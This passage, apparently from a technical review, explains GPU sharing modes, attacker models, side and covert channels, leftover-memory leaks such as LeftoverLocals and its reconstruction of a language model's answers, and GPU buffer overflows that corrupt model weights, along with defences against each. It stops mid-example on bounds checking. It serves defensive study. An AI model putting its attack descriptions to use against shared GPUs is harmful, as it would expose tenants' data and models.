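# Techniques for Securing Shared GPUs Against Side Channels, Memory Attacks and Isolation Failures

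## How GPUs work, how they are shared and who might attack them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs one short program on thousands of pieces of data at the same time. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images, mostly for video games. Neural networks use the same kind of arithmetic as drawing images, and GPUs now run most machine learning. Wang and Oswald (2024) write in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that GPUs train neural networks 10 to 30 times faster than ordinary processors (CPUs).

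A data-centre GPU is expensive, and a single job often leaves much of it idle, so owners let several customers share one GPU or one multi-GPU server. These customers, called tenants, have no reason to trust one another. GPU security concerns what one tenant could learn about another or do to them, and what the machine's owner could do to all of them. Researchers have studied NVIDIA's GPUs far more than AMD's, Intel's or Arm's, so most of the known detail is about NVIDIA. The company documents little beyond cache capacities, and much of what else is known comes from people who inferred the memory system's structure by timing memory accesses.

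### From launch to result

A program that runs on the GPU is called a GPU kernel, which is different from the operating-system kernel, the core of Linux or Windows. An application on the CPU launches the GPU kernel. On NVIDIA hardware, it usually does this through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. The call goes to the driver, which consists of a library inside the application's process and a module inside the operating-system kernel.

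Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, captured what the library sends. The library translates the call into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer. It adds an entry with the buffer's address and length to a ring-shaped queue, then writes the queue's number to a GPU register called the doorbell. The GPU then fetches the entry, reads the commands and passes them to the compute engine for GPU kernels or the copy engine for data transfers.

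The operating system's driver module maps the doorbell into the application's memory once, during set-up. After that, the application can launch work on the GPU without a system call, which saves time on every launch. But this leaves the operating system with no natural point at which to inspect a launch, so a defence has to act during set-up, inside the GPU, or in a modified driver.

A channel is a queue and its saved state. The driver collects channels into timeslice groups and lists the groups for the GPU's hardware scheduler, which gives each group a turn (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *VUDA*, 2026). When a group's turn comes, the GPU splits the group's GPU kernels into blocks of threads and places each block on a streaming multiprocessor (SM), roughly the counterpart of a CPU core. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that the B200, a data-centre GPU, has 148 SMs.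 Inside an SM, threads run in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. Each thread keeps its working values in registers. The threads of a block can also exchange data through "shared memory", a small on-chip store that is shared between threads of one program, not between tenants.

A warp that loads from memory can produce 32 different addresses at once. The SM merges them into as few memory transactions as it can, which is known as coalescing. Thirty-two neighbouring four-byte values fit into one 128-byte cache line, while 32 scattered ones may need 32 lines. The time a load takes therefore depends on its addresses, and so on any secret that determines them.

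Each SM has its own first-level (L1) cache. In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured an L1 hit at 31 clock cycles on the H20, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. L1 and shared memory use the same pool, which is officially 256 KiB, of which the researchers could account for 249 KiB. A load that misses L1 crosses an on-chip network to the L2 cache, which all SMs share, and continues to device memory if it misses there too.

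Anyone who can run a GPU kernel and read a clock can tell which of these levels a value came from. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) plots latency against the amount of data a program touches, on one Blackwell and one Hopper chip. Latency jumps when the data outgrows each cache, at about 128 or 256 KB for L1 and about 30 or 60 MB for L2. Since all SMs share L2, one program can also push another's data out of it, which slows the other program's next load of that data.

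Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU must translate into physical ones. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) holds recent translations. In the design that *Dead on Arrival* (2026) describes, a small TLB serves the SM and a larger one serves the whole GPU. If both miss, one of 16 hardware units walks through the page tables, which list where each page of memory lies. The warp waits, typically for hundreds of cycles, and longer if all 16 units are busy. NVIDIA's A100 has three TLB levels, according to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024). The two papers differ on when translation happens. *Dead on Arrival* places it before the caches, while the 2024 paper places it after a miss in the L1 cache. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the L1 cache uses virtual-address bits to select a slot, which fits the 2024 paper's account better.

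Page tables keep processes apart on a GPU. Each process has its own GPU context, with its own address space and page tables (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026). The driver module writes the tables, and the GPU's memory management unit checks each access against them, so a process cannot address a page that its tables do not map. But the tables are stored in GPU memory, like the data they protect, and one wrong bit in an entry can make it point to another process's page.

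If the page is not on the GPU, the memory management unit records a fault and interrupts the CPU, the driver has the page copied from main memory, and the GPU repeats the load. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) trace this path in detail in *PAGE404*. It matters here because the GPU then depends on a driver that several tenants may share.

The two main kinds of device memory are GDDR and HBM. Workstation cards such as the RTX A6000 use GDDR, which consists of separate chips on the circuit board. Data-centre GPUs mostly use HBM, which consists of stacks of memory beside the processor in the same package; the B200 has 192 GB of it. The GPU kernel writes its results to device memory, and a copy engine moves them to main memory without the CPU's help. The IOMMU, host hardware on that route, restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. After its last command, the GPU writes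 an agreed value to an agreed address, and the waiting application reads it and continues.

### Ways of sharing

By default, processes on one GPU take turns, an arrangement called time slicing that is implemented with Xu and colleagues' timeslice groups. An administrator can also use time slicing to share one GPU among several users. For example, Kubernetes, a system that places containers on servers, can list one GPU as four "replicas" and give each to a different user. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) warns that replicas have no memory isolation, which seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' separate page tables. The warning probably means that a process can still use up the memory its neighbour needs, even though it cannot address its neighbour's pages. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes such a case,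 in which one user's program runs out of memory and disturbs the others.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead runs several processes at the same time. Xu and colleagues found that all the clients' channels join one timeslice group, while each client keeps its own page tables. GPU kernels from different clients can then occupy the same SM. An administrator can cap a client's share of the threads, but the cap doesn't reserve capacity for any client. More seriously, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a fatal fault in one client reaches every client on that GPU, with no indication of which client caused it, and all of them must exit before the service restarts. By default, the clients must also belong to one user account. A multi-user mode removes this restriction "while dropping isolation between users".

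Wang and Oswald write that MPS is unsuitable for tenants who distrust each other because it lacks address-space isolation. NVIDIA's documentation contradicts the claim about isolation and is the better authority on it, at least for GPUs since the Volta generation of 2017. But the way MPS handles faults is enough to make it unsuitable for these tenants.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into instances. According to NVIDIA's *Concepts*, the A100 has eight slices of memory and seven of SMs, which an administrator can combine into as many as seven instances. On the 40 GB model, the smallest instance has one slice of each, or 5 GB of memory and a seventh of the SMs. NVIDIA's *Introduction* lists separate on-chip network ports, L2 banks, memory controllers and memory buses for each instance, but researchers have since found units that all instances share. An administrator can split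 an instance further into compute instances, which have separate SMs but share memory, so different tenants should be in separate full instances.

The vGPU product shares a GPU among virtual machines. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, presents a share of the GPU to each machine as its own device. NVIDIA's *Overview* describes a fixed block of memory that stays reserved until the vGPU is removed. The vGPU's share of computing can be a time slice or a MIG instance, and two Blackwell server cards also allow time slices within a MIG instance. Each virtual machine loads its own driver and uses the vGPU as it would a whole GPU.

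A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network on a shared operating-system kernel. It does not divide the GPU, so an administrator combines it with time slicing, MPS or MIG. All the containers depend on one driver module. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that vGPU is not available on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm CPU to a Hopper GPU, so a MIG instance inside a container is the strongest separation a tenant can get there. The remaining option is to pass a whole GPU through to one virtual machine, without sharing the chip.

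| Way of sharing | What it separates | What stays common |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | Turns on the GPU; page tables of each process | SMs and caches in turn; memory capacity; the driver |
| MPS | Address spaces; optional caps on threads and memory | SMs, caches, memory bandwidth, scheduling hardware; fatal faults; the driver |
| MIG | SMs, L2 banks, memory and its controllers; faults | Some GPU-wide units; the driver, if tenants use containers |
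| vGPU, time-sliced | A fixed block of memory; guest drivers; faults | SMs and engines in turn; the hypervisor and its vGPU manager |
| vGPU on MIG | Everything MIG separates, plus guest drivers | Some GPU-wide units; the hypervisor and its vGPU manager |
| Containers alone | Files, processes and network | The operating-system kernel, the driver and the undivided GPU |
| Whole GPU passed to one virtual machine | The entire GPU, while the machine holds it | The server, its buses and power; the same GPU for the next tenant |

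Stronger separation makes sharing less flexible. Time slicing lets one user take the whole chip while the others are idle, but a MIG instance keeps its size even when its tenant has no work. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work on its Kubernetes cloud service and time slicing for experiments.

### Three attackers

The first kind of attacker is another tenant, who rents a share of the same GPU or server and runs ordinary programs without administrator rights. This attacker can measure only what the hardware exposes to any program, which is still a fair amount, and can buy or rent the same GPU model to practise on. Lin and colleagues and Nazaraliyev and colleagues both assume only this level of access. Getting onto the same machine as a chosen victim takes some effort, but earlier research has shown practical ways to do it.

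An attacker who operates the machine has far more power. Wang and Oswald describe this attacker as someone who controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS, and who can pause a victim's program, choose when it runs and decide where its memory is placed. The operator might be the cloud company, a dishonest employee or an intruder who has broken into the host. Hardly anything in the table helps against them, because whoever controls the driver can write the page tables. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas that even the operator cannot read, are designed for this case.

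An attacker with physical access can record the chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions, disturb its voltage or clock until it makes an error they can exploit, or open the package and use a laser or fine probes on the chip itself.

The three types of attacker overlap. Wang and Oswald note that fault attacks on GPUs often use software controls for voltage and frequency, without any instruments. Lin and colleagues used an unprivileged GPU program to gain full administrator control of the host, which gave a tenant the powers of an operator. A defence that works only against tenants is less useful if a tenant can gain those powers.

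### Leaks and how to measure them

A side channel is an unintended effect of a computation, such as its timing, from which an observer can infer secret data. A covert channel is a hidden path over which two cooperating programs pass data despite a rule that separates them. Both can often use the same hardware, such as a cache shared by two tenants. One tenant fills part of the cache, waits, and then times how long it takes to load the same data again. Slow loads mean that the other tenant used that part of the cache in between. This is a side channel if the other tenant is an unsuspecting victim, and a covert channel if it is a planted program that accesses the cache to signal ones and zeros.

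A covert channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, so it is a less direct threat than a side channel. It does show how much a component can leak when the sender and receiver work together.

Researchers rate covert channels by bits per second and error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong. Nazaraliyev and colleagues built one between two tenants of a GH200 that carried 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. At that speed, sending a 128-bit encryption key takes about 15 milliseconds, while sending the weights of a language model with seven billion 16-bit parameters would take about five months.

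The two numbers belong together, because correcting errors uses up part of the speed. If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, a channel with raw speed *R* can carry at most

*C* = *R* × (1 − *H*(*p*)), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

reliable bits per second. The 8,500 shrink to about 7,500. A faster variant of the same channel ran at 15,500 bits per second with roughly 5% errors, and it still comes out ahead, at about 11,000. At 50% errors nothing gets through, whatever the raw speed.

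Researchers usually measure a side-channel attack by its classification accuracy, which is how often the attacker picks the right item from a known list. Nazaraliyev and colleagues told ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy means little without the length of the list, and it doesn't measure how the attack performs on programs outside the list. When the secret is a quantity, researchers report the average error instead. The same team estimated how many tokens (pieces of words) a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

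The main drawbacks of defences are slowdown, the extra running time compared with an unprotected run, and memory overhead, the share of memory the defence uses. Lin and colleagues report that on GPUs with GDDR, error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that memory can detect or repair flipped ones, reduce speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6%, or nearly 3 GB on a 48 GB card. Some users turn the protection off for this reason, so these drawbacks partly determine whether a defence is used.

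### The view from 2018

In *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs*, Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues (2018) reviewed roughly the field's first decade of research. They divided attacks into passive ones, which leak information without changing the system, and active ones, which alter its data or operation. They classed reading leftover data, side channels and covert channels as passive, and malware, buffer overflows (writing past the end of a memory area) and denial of service as active. In one of their examples, someone hid a bitcoin miner in the player software of ESEA, a video-game service, and the miner overheated players' machines.

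The survey remains useful largely for its explanation of why CPU defences do not carry over to GPUs. The CPU cannot monitor a GPU kernel once it is running, so a tool that tracks secret data through a program cannot follow the data onto the GPU. Antivirus software could not read GPU programs because their machine language was proprietary. The driver managed the data on the GPU, and drivers had faced less scrutiny than operating systems. A GPU also has several kinds of memory with different lifetimes and access rules, and each needs its own protection. Vendors moved functions between hardware and software from one generation to the next and documented little of this.

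NVIDIA opened the source code of its driver module in 2022, but the library that builds the commands is still closed. The CPU also still cannot observe what the GPU is doing, as the launch path shows.

The survey also listed obstacles to attackers, but these points have held up less well. Mittal and colleagues wrote that only one process could use the GPU at a time, so an attacker could recover only the last state the previous process left. MPS and MIG have since made it routine for tenants to run at the same time, which means one can observe another's activity as it happens.

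NVIDIA's 2016 P100 GPU had 16 GB of memory and a 4 MB L2 cache. The Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA described in July 2026, has 224 SMs on two dies and up to 288 GB of HBM4. It has built-in support for MIG and for confidential computing, which runs a workload inside trusted execution environments. In 2018, the typical secrets on a GPU were encryption keys and rendered web pages. GPUs are now mainly used to train and run large language models, so one GPU may hold a company's model and its customers' prompts at the same time.

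The survey's two classes, active and passive, also no longer fit every attack. Its list of attack types omits injected faults, and Lin and colleagues' attack belongs to both classes because it corrupts page tables, which is active, to read other processes' keys, which is passive.

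## Erasing data left behind in GPU memory

When a program frees device memory, the driver may only mark the space as available. The old contents stay in the memory chips until another program overwrites them or the GPU loses power. Page tables don't protect this data, because the next process to receive the page is allowed to read it.

Shared memory and registers have no page tables. The GPU assigns them to a block of threads when the block starts and takes them back when it ends. A GPU kernel that reads its shared memory before writing to it can therefore see whatever the previous kernel left there. Secrets also end up in device memory without the programmer choosing to put them there, because the compiler moves some values to device memory when a GPU kernel needs more registers than the chip can provide. This is known as spilling.

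Erasing data left in GPU memory takes time. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) suspected in *CUDA Leaks* that manufacturers had skipped this step for speed. They found no official statement on whether NVIDIA's software zeroed freed memory.

### The early tests

Di Pietro and colleagues tested two NVIDIA GPUs, a Fermi and a newer Kepler, using ordinary CUDA programs without administrator rights. In shared memory, a second process recovered everything the first had written, in the same order. This worked only until the first process exited, because the CUDA software then zeroed shared memory. In device memory, the second process recovered everything after the first had exited, provided it allocated the same amount of memory.

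The third leak was more serious because a process that spilled registers on the Kepler card could read device memory that another running process still owned. It could not change that memory. The researchers tried to corrupt a victim's calculations in 1,000 runs, and every result was correct. They attributed the leak to a probable bug in memory isolation, so zeroing memory alone would not have fixed it.

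Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, extended the device-memory test to virtual machines and Amazon's cloud. They wrote recognisable strings to the GPU, then switched users, rebooted, reset the GPU or replaced the virtual machine, and searched for the strings. With error-correcting codes (ECC) off, the strings survived everything except a hard reboot. A new virtual machine could read data left by the previous one, under both hypervisors they tested.

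With ECC on, a reset or a reboot cleared the memory. Switching users cleared it only if the driver was set to unload between programs. The team concluded that loading the driver triggered the clearing, and that ECC required it because the stored check bits have to match the data from the start. The security benefit was a side effect, and anyone who turned ECC off to gain memory lost that protection. The dependence on ECC may also explain why, in a study that Mittal and colleagues describe, data survived a GPU reset and only a hard reboot removed it.

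Amazon's default settings enabled ECC and let the driver unload. The team found leftover data within one customer's virtual machine when ECC was off, but did not confirm any leak between customers. Amazon told them it dealt with the problem before giving a machine to a new customer, but did not explain how.

Ordinary desktop programs also leave sensitive data in GPU memory. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2017), Zhou, Diao and colleagues recovered credit card numbers and email text left there by programs such as Google Chrome and Adobe's PDF reader.

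### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that many GPUs still leaked shared memory between processes. The flaw, CVE-2023-4969, is called LeftoverLocals because shared memory is known as "local memory" in the programming interface OpenCL. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs. An attacker needs only permission to run GPU programs, and containers did not stop the attack.

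AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units (AMD's equivalent of SMs), each with 64 KB of shared memory. A single GPU kernel can read all of this memory, about 5.5 MB. The researchers attacked a language model with seven billion parameters and about 33 layers. Each query exposed about 5.5 MB per layer, or roughly 181 MB in total.

The leaked data is far too little to copy the model, but it is enough for the attacker to identify a publicly available one and download its weights. The input to the model's last layer is only 4 KB, so all of it fits in shared memory. The attacker can combine this input with the public weights to recompute each word of the answer. The reconstructed text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow. For this demonstration, the researchers had replaced one of the victim software's calculation routines with a more typical one. They say a more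 complex method would work without this change.

| Vendor | Test result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked on two Radeon cards and one integrated GPU | Optional driver mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Leaked on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; in January 2024 the iPad seemed fixed, the MacBook did not |
| Qualcomm | Leaked on two Android phones | Firmware update for some devices |
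| Imagination | No leak on the one device tested, but Google found it on others | Fix in its December 2023 driver kit |
| Arm | Leftover data, which Arm traced to the same process | None; Arm says its GPUs are unaffected |
| NVIDIA | Only zeros | None; NVIDIA says its GPUs are unaffected |
| Intel | Only zeros | No reply to the researchers |

Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA may have avoided this flaw because earlier researchers had already exposed similar leaks on its GPUs. NVIDIA's assurance applies to the flaw in shared memory and doesn't cover what happens to freed device memory.

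An open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared shared memory after each computation, but it used a separate GPU kernel to do so. An attacker's kernel could run between the computation and the clearing and read the data. To prevent this, the computation and the clearing have to run as one uninterrupted step.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that prevents processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears data between them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, a small program clears shared memory and registers before the next process starts. The GPU's firmware runs this program, as Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* explains. AMD expects the slowdown to depend mainly on how many processes would otherwise have run at the same time, and less on the clearing itself.

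An administrator still had to turn the mode on as of February 2026, when AMD last revised *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which recommends the same mode against a related leak of pixel data from registers. Drivers with the mode for AMD's embedded processors did not come out until January 31, 2026. Owners of some older data-centre cards, such as the Radeon Instinct MI25, have to ask AMD for a fix.

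It is less clear whether older Apple devices have been fixed. Apple's statement in the record kept by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists only the M3 and A17 as fixed, and the record has not changed since January 2024. Microsoft closed its report of the flaw, commenting that the behaviour was "by design".

### When to clear

A driver can zero device memory whenever a program allocates it, as operating systems do with main memory. This stops the next program from reading leftover data through normal allocation. It doesn't clear shared memory or registers, which programs don't allocate this way, and old data stays in device memory until a program allocates that space again. Maurice and colleagues showed that an administrator on a non-virtualized machine could read device memory directly, without allocating any. The same method returned only meaningless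 values in a virtual machine.

Clearing GPU memory when a program releases it shortens the time that secrets stay there. This works best when the driver does it, because a program that crashes never reaches its own clean-up code. A separate clean-up program isn't reliable either. Maurice and colleagues wrote one that allocated as much device memory as it could and overwrote it, but fragmentation prevented it from allocating some areas, and they later recovered data from them. Clearing at release also misses shared memory and registers.

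On-chip memory such as shared memory needs clearing at the end of each GPU kernel or whenever the GPU switches to another process. Programmers can add code that zeroes shared memory, but they have to keep the compiler from removing it as useless. They also rarely control the libraries that run most of the computation in machine learning. Clearing only on a switch adds less overhead, but it protects a tenant only if no other tenant's program runs on the same compute unit before the switch. This is probably why AMD's mode makes processes take turns. Device memory has to keep its contents across switches because a program's next GPU kernel may need them.

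A cloud provider can also clear the GPU between customers. On the NVIDIA data-centre cards that Maurice and colleagues tested, resetting the GPU with ECC on cleared device memory. Clearing between customers does not slow down running programs, but it does not protect users of the same virtual machine from one another, or tenants who share a GPU at the same time.

How much time does clearing take? Assume a GPU with 80 GB of device memory that it can overwrite at 2 TB per second:

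80 GB ÷ 2,000 GB/s = 0.04 s, or 40 milliseconds.

For shared memory, assume 64 KB per compute unit, and that each unit can write 128 bytes per clock cycle at 2 GHz. The units work in parallel, so their number doesn't matter:

65,536 bytes ÷ 128 bytes per cycle = 512 cycles, or about 0.26 microseconds.

Zeroing all of device memory once therefore takes as long as clearing shared memory after about 156,000 GPU kernels. A language model that runs 1,000 GPU kernels per token reaches that number after 156 tokens, but the clearing adds only about a quarter of a millisecond to each token. Both delays look acceptable. A 40-millisecond pause to zero device memory between customers is negligible, although a program that keeps allocating and freeing large buffers would have to wait for zeroing each time.

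Clearing can be much slower than this in practice. Di Pietro and colleagues found that clearing shared memory added 0.27 milliseconds per GPU kernel on the Fermi card and 1.66 on the Kepler card. The delay was the same however much shared memory they used, so most of it was probably a fixed overhead. Their conclusion that the fix would not noticeably affect performance is reasonable for one long kernel, but if each token required 1,000 short kernels, 0.27 milliseconds per kernel would add more than a quarter of a second per token. For device memory, the delay grew in proportion to the size of the buffer.

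*EraseMe* (Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani, 2019) reports that, in preliminary tests, a partial defence made it more than ten times harder to reconstruct an image from leftover data. Encrypting device memory with a separate key for each tenant would make leftover data unreadable without zeroing it.

### Finding what needs clearing

Much of the data a GPU program leaves in memory isn't secret, so clearing only the sensitive parts could save time. Taint tracking can find these parts by marking the secret inputs as tainted and following them through the program. If either operand of a calculation is tainted, so is the result.

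*GPU Taint Tracking* (Hayes, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the first taint-tracking system for GPUs, a research prototype that adds tracking code to compiled programs. Tracking every instruction would be very slow, so the tool first analyses the program in two passes, one to find values that secret data could reach and the other to find values that could later reach memory. It tracks only the values found by both passes. This excludes much of a typical GPU program, which spends many instructions on thread numbers and addresses. The tool also keeps part of its record of tainted data in spare registers, which are much faster than device memory.

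Together, these measures reduced the slowdown by 87% on average. Even so, the tracked programs took three times as long as the originals on average, and 5.7 times as long in the worst case.

Clearing adds much less overhead than tracking. Each thread zeroes its own tainted registers and spilled values just before it ends, but shared memory can be cleared only after every thread in the block has finished. Across seven test programs, clearing increased the running time by 0.26% to 13.05%, and the increase exceeded 1% only in the two programs that had to clear shared memory. In an encryption program whose shared memory never held secrets, selective clearing took 47 milliseconds, while clearing everything took 407 milliseconds.

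The tool determines which registers to clear by analyzing the program before it runs. A user who only wants registers erased could therefore probably do without most of the resource-intensive tracking. This matters because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, programmers cannot reliably clear registers or spilled values themselves, since the compiler decides where those values go.

Taint tracking depends on someone marking the right inputs as secret, and anything derived from an unmarked input stays in memory. NVIDIA does not publish its GPUs' machine language, so the team used unofficial methods to edit programs for one Maxwell-generation GPU. Di Pietro and colleagues had earlier proposed that programmers tag sensitive variables in the source code, but they warned that an attacker could use the tags to find the sensitive data.

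Even completely clearing a GPU's memory doesn't guarantee that the data is gone, because copies often remain in main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes tests on a server that ran the language model Qwen3.5-9B partly on a GPU. Of sixteen marked strings placed in prompts, nine were found in main memory immediately after a request, and all sixteen were recoverable after two more requests. Clearing data while the server ran reduced the exposure with little loss of speed, but prompts from 11 of 12 previous tenants were still recoverable.

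## Stopping GPU programs from writing outside their memory

A faulty or manipulated program can overwrite data that is still in use. CUDA and OpenCL are based on C and C++, which let a program write to any address it calculates. None of these languages checks that the address lies inside the intended buffer, the block of memory reserved for the data. A write past the end of a buffer is called a buffer overflow.

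Suppose a GPU kernel has a buffer of 256 bytes (0x100 in hexadecimal) that starts at address 0x12345600. The buffer holds 64 four-byte numbers, indexed from 0 to 63. If an unexpected input makes the kernel write to index 64, the write goes to 0x12345700, the first byte after the buffer. The page tables allow this if the same process owns that memory, because they only keep processes apart.

An overflow therefore mostly harms the process that contains the bug. But when one process serves several customers, one customer's input could trigger an overflow that corrupts the others' results. Under MPS, a stray access to an unmapped page can also cause a fatal fault that stops every client. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) cites a study of 175 GPU programs that found 13 overflows in seven of them.

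### From an overflow to a corrupted model

Early research suggested that overflows on GPUs were hard to exploit. In 2016, tests on GPUs older than the Volta generation showed that an overflow could redirect a program by overwriting a function pointer, which stores the address of code to run. But the researchers could not find where the GPU kept the return address, which determines where a program continues after a function ends. They also concluded that a GPU would not run data as code.

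Guo and colleagues tested a newer card, the RTX 3080, and found that neither conclusion holds for it. The compiler keeps a function's return address in a register unless the function is recursive or has too many local variables. In those cases, the return address goes onto the thread's stack in device memory, where an overflow can overwrite it. A special address translation normally limits each thread to its own stack, but the page tables also map the stacks at ordinary addresses, so an overflow in another buffer can reach the stack of any active thread in the program. The GPU also ran data as code and let programs modify their own code.

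To test the effect on machine learning, the team planted an overflow in a routine that processes input for image classifiers and triggered it with oversized inputs. Overwriting a tenth of the first layer's weights with large values reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 87% to 10%, equivalent to guessing among its ten categories. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 94% to 0.09%, and ResNet-50's fell from 85% to 58%. In a second attack, where the team could not choose the values it wrote, changing the same share of weights reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in three of the four models.

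The experiment shows what an attacker could do with a suitable bug, but it doesn't show that common machine-learning software contains one. Guo and colleagues think it probably does, although the earlier automated testing they cite found only crashes and wrong results.

Overflows became more dangerous once GPUs could use the CPU's memory directly. Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM), a feature of recent versions of Linux and NVIDIA's driver, gives GPU kernels access to ordinary main memory. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues present what they call the first attack to exploit this access from the GPU. An older method, in which a program opens selected buffers in main memory to the GPU, carries a similar risk. In *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran ten out-of-bounds tests on such buffers, and all ten succeeded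 on each of three GPUs.

Programs that store many pointers (memory addresses) in their data are also more exposed. Overwriting a pointer can change where the program writes next or which code it runs, while overwriting an ordinary number usually just corrupts a result. HMM makes such programs easier to write because it lets a GPU kernel follow pointers in data structures that the CPU built.

Some standard CPU protections would make overflows harder to exploit. NVIDIA's page-table entries have a read-only bit, which the driver left unset even on pages that hold code. When Guo and colleagues set it, the GPU blocked writes to the page. Stopping the GPU from running data as code would take a new bit in the entries. NVIDIA also supports address randomisation, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict where code and data are. But one driver library containing code useful to attackers always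 loads at the same address, and randomisation doesn't work under vGPU.

The team reported its findings to NVIDIA in October 2023. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) still concluded that GPUs urgently need stronger protection. Even with all these measures, an overflow could change a model's weights, which are ordinary data. Preventing that requires checking the memory accesses themselves.

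### Checks in software

A canary is a known value placed next to a buffer. If the value has changed, something has written past the buffer's edge. Research tools such as GMOD and clARMOR put canaries on both sides of each buffer and check them periodically or when the program ends. Mittal and colleagues describe a tool that does this for OpenCL programs by intercepting their memory requests and enlarging each buffer.

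In the example, the canary would start at 0x12345700, and the stray write would change it. The tool would detect the change only later, when the damage might already be done. Canaries also miss reads, which change nothing, and writes that skip the canary and land at an address such as 0x12345900. Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2% or less for GMOD, whereas *Let-Me-In* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2025) lists a factor of 3.06.

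NVIDIA's own tool, Compute Sanitizer, has a memcheck component that adds checks to a compiled program as it runs and looks for accesses to memory that belongs to no buffer. According to NVIDIA, memcheck can "precisely detect and report" out-of-bounds accesses to global, local and shared memory. But Singh and colleagues tested it on GMSBench, their suite of 149 small programs with one memory error each, and memcheck caught only 18 of the 144 errors of the kinds it covers.

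In the example, memcheck reports the write if 0x12345700 belongs to no buffer, but usually misses it if another buffer in use starts there. Similarly, memcheck can catch a program using a freed buffer, but not once a new buffer occupies the same space.

GMSBench covers many kinds of error regardless of how common they are, so the result does not show that memcheck misses seven out of eight bugs in practice. For instance, 38 of the tests concern threads' local memory, but Ibn Ziad and colleagues profiled 28 GPU kernels and found that none of them used it.

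Memcheck is also too slow for production use. Lee, Chung and colleagues found that programs took about 33 times as long to run with it on average, though a summary table in the same paper gives 72 times, which is close to their result for a software version of their own design. Since CUDA 13.1, NVIDIA has offered a compiler option that builds memcheck's checks into the program. NVIDIA says this improves detection.

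A compiler can do more than a tool that sees only the finished program, because it can trace where each pointer came from. *cuCatch* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler-based tool that uses this ability. It keeps bounds information in a table with four bytes for every 32 bytes of program memory, an overhead of 12.5%. When a function starts, the program looks up the bounds of the pointers that function will use, carries these bounds through later calculations, and checks them before accessing memory. cuCatch therefore catches the write to 0x12345700 even if another buffer starts there. It does not cover buffers that a GPU kernel allocates while running, or overflows from one field of a data structure into the next.

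*CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach that works on existing NVIDIA GPUs, combining tags in pointers with bounds stored alongside each buffer. Across 44 programs, including two Llama language models, the average slowdown was 13% and the memory overhead was 0.3%. According to the project's page, its detection accuracy is 100%, but Singh and colleagues point out that the public test set has only 33 tests and covers a limited range of errors. CuSafe is open source, and its low overhead probably makes it the most practical option today for people who can recompile their programs.

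### Checks in hardware

*Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents GPUShield, which keeps a table of buffer bounds for each GPU kernel. The unused upper bits of a pointer hold the buffer's number in the table. When the kernel accesses memory, the hardware uses this number to look up the bounds and can check a whole warp at once.

With 57-bit addresses, a 64-bit pointer has only seven spare bits, enough for 128 buffers. One of the GPU kernels that Ibn Ziad and colleagues profiled had 1,184 buffers. GPUShield also keeps its table fixed while a GPU kernel runs, so it cannot detect when a program uses a buffer after freeing it. It treats the stacks as one large region and misses overflows within that region. It can also fail to check pointers inside data structures, which are common with HMM.

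Let-Me-In (LMI) stores a five-bit code for each buffer's size in the pointer itself, so it needs no table of buffer bounds. It rounds each buffer up to a power of two, with a minimum of 256 bytes, and starts the buffer at a multiple of that size. The hardware can then work out the bounds from the pointer's address and the size code.

The example's addresses come from Lee, Chung and colleagues' explanation of LMI. The buffer has 256 bytes, or 2⁸, so the lowest eight bits of the pointer may change but the rest of the address must stay the same:

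- Adding 255 to 0x12345600 gives 0x123456FF. Only the lowest eight bits change, so the pointer remains valid.
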